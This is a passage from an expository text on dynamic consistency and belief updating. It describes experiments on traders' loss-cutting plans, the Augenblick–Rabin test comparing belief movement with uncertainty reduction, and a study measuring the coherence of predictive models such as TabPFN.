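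*When Allais meets Ulysses* tested the same people on several versions of the problem and found that violations of reduction depended heavily on the size of the probabilities. Someone who violates reduction may value a gamble differently when it comes in two stages, as one of the agents in the section on risk did, and still carry out every plan. Choosing differently in one-stage and two-stage problems is therefore not enough to show dynamic inconsistency.

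Adam Dominiak, Peter Dürsch and Jean-Philippe Lefort ran a similar test for ambiguity in 2012, using a version of Ellsberg's urn in which participants learned something about the colour of the ball before choosing. Participants more often ignored outcomes that were no longer possible than carried out their plans. The result shows which of the two requirements people tend to give up, but Machina and McClennen could accept it without changing their views, because they were arguing about which one people *should* give up.

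### Plans to cut losses

Heimer and colleagues studied the same kind of reversal over longer sequences, first among traders and then in experiments. They published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, but the figures here are from the 2023 working paper.

The trading records cover 187,521 customers of an online brokerage between 2013 and 2015, most of whom bet on exchange rates with borrowed money. The brokerage required everyone who opened a position to set a loss and a gain at which it would automatically close the position. Traders could later move these limits or close the position by hand. The initial limits therefore record part of each trader's contingent plan, which an ordinary record of purchases and sales leaves out.

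Most often, 46 percent of traders set a smaller loss limit than gain limit, 32 percent did the opposite, and 22 percent set equal limits. Once a position was open, traders most often responded to a loss by moving the loss limit further away, and to a gain by selling before reaching the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowing, the gain limit on the median position was initially 3.94 percentage points larger than the loss limit. By the time the trader closed the position, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

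These traders may have been learning. A recent fall in an exchange rate could be evidence about where it will go next, and a trader can read the news while holding a position. Heimer and colleagues think learning is unlikely to explain much, because the median position lasted only 3.6 hours, but a currency trader may learn a lot in that time.

In their main experiment, everyone knew the odds before choosing, so the results of their gambles gave them no new information about the odds. The experiment offered 295 people fair gambles with a 50-cent stake and an even chance of doubling it or losing it. One group could take a single gamble. A second could take up to 26 in a row, stopping whenever they liked. A third faced the same sequence but had to set a gain limit and a loss limit before deciding whether to start, and could not change them afterwards. Everyone saw ten sample results before choosing.

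| | With binding plans | Choosing round by round |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with a loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Finished with a gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The figures for binding plans come from simulating the limits people chose. Of those who started with a binding plan, 84.0 percent planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the average loss limit. People who chose round by round did the reverse and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first gamble than after winning it.

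Suppose someone plans to stop after losing 50 cents or winning $1.50. Ignoring the limit of 26 rounds, she has a 75 percent chance of the small loss and a 25 percent chance of the large gain. If she reverses the plan and stops after winning 50 cents or losing $1.50, she has a 75 percent chance of a small gain and a 25 percent chance of a large loss. Both policies have an expected payoff of zero, but they suit different tastes for risk. Heimer and colleagues find that prospect theory fits the choices best. In that theory, people give small chances too much weight, which makes the unlikely large gain attractive at the start, and after losing, they take risks to break even.

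Some participants seem to have foreseen the problem. The share willing to start was 13 percentage points higher when they could bind themselves to a plan, as one would expect if some were sophisticated in Strotz's sense. But people were just as willing to start in another version where the limits were only advisory, and most of them then broke their limits.

Every gamble is fair, so neither the planners nor the loss-chasers lose money on average. An agent that values money linearly would be indifferent between all these policies, so the experiment can't show that breaking the plan is irrational by that standard. To say that people were worse off, Heimer and colleagues need a reason to trust the plan over the later choice. They acknowledge that psychological distortions may affect both. They also ran a separate study that described the same choices differently, and they think its results support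 the plan. Even if they are right about these gambles, a trader's plan to cut losses may rest on the same exaggerated hope of a large win.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Experiments like these record people's plans, but many datasets contain only a sequence of changing probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for such data that does not require knowing what the person learned (*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021).

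Suppose a person's credence in some event goes from p to p′. Augenblick and Rabin measure its *movement* by the squared change, (p′ − p)², and the person's *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), which is highest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. A line of algebra gives

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

If credences satisfy the martingale condition, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Someone who updates correctly therefore becomes more certain, on average, by exactly as much as her credence moves. If her credence keeps swinging and she never becomes more certain, she is probably overreacting to what she learns.

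For the second horse, the agent's credence goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 after the report. The movement is 0.09, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. After the race, its credence goes to 1 or 0, which adds an average movement of 0.16 and removes the remaining 0.16 of uncertainty. The cautious agent that moved only to 0.6 or 0.4 has a movement of 0.01 after the report and an average of 0.20 after the race. Its total movement is 0.21, while uncertainty falls by 0.25, so it moves 16 percent too little.

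One long record can be evidence that someone is updating incorrectly. If a person who updates correctly starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer, the expected movement is 0.25, so the probability that it exceeds 5 is at most one in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin can lower that cutoff to 2.07, which a forecaster who swings between 0.3 and 0.7 exceeds after 13 swings. With many records, Augenblick and Rabin compare the average movement with the average reduction in uncertainty.

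| Source of the probabilities | Data | Movement divided by reduction |
|---|---|---|
| volunteer forecasters | 3,408 people, 291 world events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 sports events | 1.046 |

The forecasters' credences moved 20 percent more than their gain in certainty justified. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so some may have answered carelessly. But random error alone could explain the result only if it were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a credence of 0.5. The tendency was also fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other half.

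The betting market came much closer to the standard, and its figure fell to 1.012 after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. A market can pass the test even if the people in it don't, since their errors may cancel out. A market also has no single set of beliefs, so the test has to treat its prices as if they were one person's credences.

FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from how often teams won from similar positions in past games. Such a method can go wrong if it ignores earlier scores in the game. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, teams that are 2–0 up always win and teams that are 2–1 up win 75 percent of the time. If an algorithm uses only the current score, its estimate drops from 100 to 75 percent when a team that was 2–0 up concedes, although that team is still certain to win. The algorithm is *well calibrated* if events to which it gives a 75 percent chance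 happen 75 percent of the time, and likewise for its other estimates. This algorithm meets that standard even though it updates badly.

The test can miss bad updating. At a credence of 0.5, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever comes next, so someone who always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass, although she could have predicted every change. A person can also fail without updating badly. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.9 to events that happen 70 percent of the time, and waits for the result. Her average movement is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, but her uncertainty falls by only 0.09. She conditionalizes perfectly, and her mistake was the initial credence of 0.9. In Vovk's terms, the test measures agreement with reality, and a failure doesn't show that her credences were incoherent.

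### Models that update on imagined data

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a computer model's coherence without waiting for real outcomes. The researchers draw imaginary observations from the model's own predictions, let the model update on them, and record its new prediction. They then restore the model to its original state and repeat the process with new observations. The average of the updated predictions is the model's *expected future prediction*. The model is coherent, for that question and that kind of data, if this average equals its current prediction. This is the martingale condition, with both the weights and the later credences taken from the model.

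Exact conditionalization guarantees coherence, but most models in use only approximate it or update in some other way. Reason and colleagues let D be the *total variation distance* between a model's current predictions and its expected future predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. They prove that the most a bookmaker can guarantee himself is a share D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth.

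For example, the agent with the third horse has a credence of 0.5 in a win on Monday and is certain to have a credence of 0.25 on Thursday, so D is 0.25 and the share is 0.25/1.25 = 20 percent. Suppose the agent starts with $100. On Monday the bookmaker sells it, for $40, tickets that pay $80 if the horse wins. On Thursday he buys the same promise back for $20, which leaves the agent with $80. He can't use larger bets, because the rules require the agent's cash to cover everything it has promised to pay, without counting the tickets it holds. If the later credence depended on the report, he would also need a bet on what that credence will be, much like the insurance in the Lewis–Teller scheme.

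The upper limit comes from the same rule. Let L be the share that the agent is certain to lose. Each trade is fair when the agent makes it, so L can't exceed D multiplied by the range of possible payoffs from Monday's bets on the event. The rule about cash limits that range to 1 − L of the agent's starting wealth. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

The bound covers bets on the event and bets on the data, but not bets on combinations of the two. The cautious agent that planned to move to 0.6 or 0.4 therefore has a D of zero for a win, even though it loses ten cents on the Lewis–Teller bets. Reason and colleagues stress that coherence about one question does not imply coherence about another.

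To compare models, they use a different measure, the *incoherence ratio*. This is the squared distance between the current prediction and the expected future one, divided by the average squared distance of the updated predictions from their own average. It compares predictable drift with response to data. If a model now gives an event a probability of 0.5 and will move to 0.7 or 0.2 with equal probability, the drift is 0.05 and each update lands 0.25 from the average, so the ratio is 0.0025/0.0625 = 0.04. The third horse's agent has an infinite ratio because its change of credence is all drift.

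They also test for exact coherence with a scheme like Vovk's. A sceptic bets that each new update will move the prediction in the same direction as the average update so far. If the model is coherent, his chance of ever multiplying his capital by 20 is at most 1 in 20.

On eight real data sets, methods that condition exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero, and the test never rejected them. Accurate models were not always coherent. One version or another of TabPFN, a neural network trained to make predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight sets. But on all five sets that involved sorting items into categories, its ratio was at least ten times that of a less accurate method that came close to exact conditioning.

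Reason and colleagues then asked whether incoherence affects the decisions a model is used to make, using the example of choosing which data to collect next. One standard formula takes the model's current uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty it is expected to have after seeing the data. Another replaces the current uncertainty with the uncertainty in the expected future prediction. The two formulas give the same answer for a coherent model but can rank the options in opposite orders for an incoherent one.

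In a simple regression problem, an approximate model using the first formula got worse data than random selection would have given it. With the second formula, the same model did almost as well as one that conditioned exactly. Only the formula had changed, so the inconsistency between current and later predictions accounted for the difference.

A larger experiment tried eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial problems. The two formulas chose different data in 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model, and the first formula did worse on average for every model. For a model that conditioned exactly, the formulas never disagreed. Models with higher incoherence ratios tended to distort the formula more, but they did not tend to lose more predictive accuracy per disagreement. That loss depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the models were about equally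 incoherent, yet the formulas disagreed in 80 percent of decisions for one and 26 percent for the other, and each disagreement reduced predictive accuracy about nine times as much for the first model as for the second.

The bookmaker's bound does not measure this kind of loss, because nobody traded with these models. They lost the chance to learn from better data. A ratio of zero also does not mean that a model's choices are good, since a model that conditions exactly on false assumptions is perfectly coherent and can still be badly wrong.
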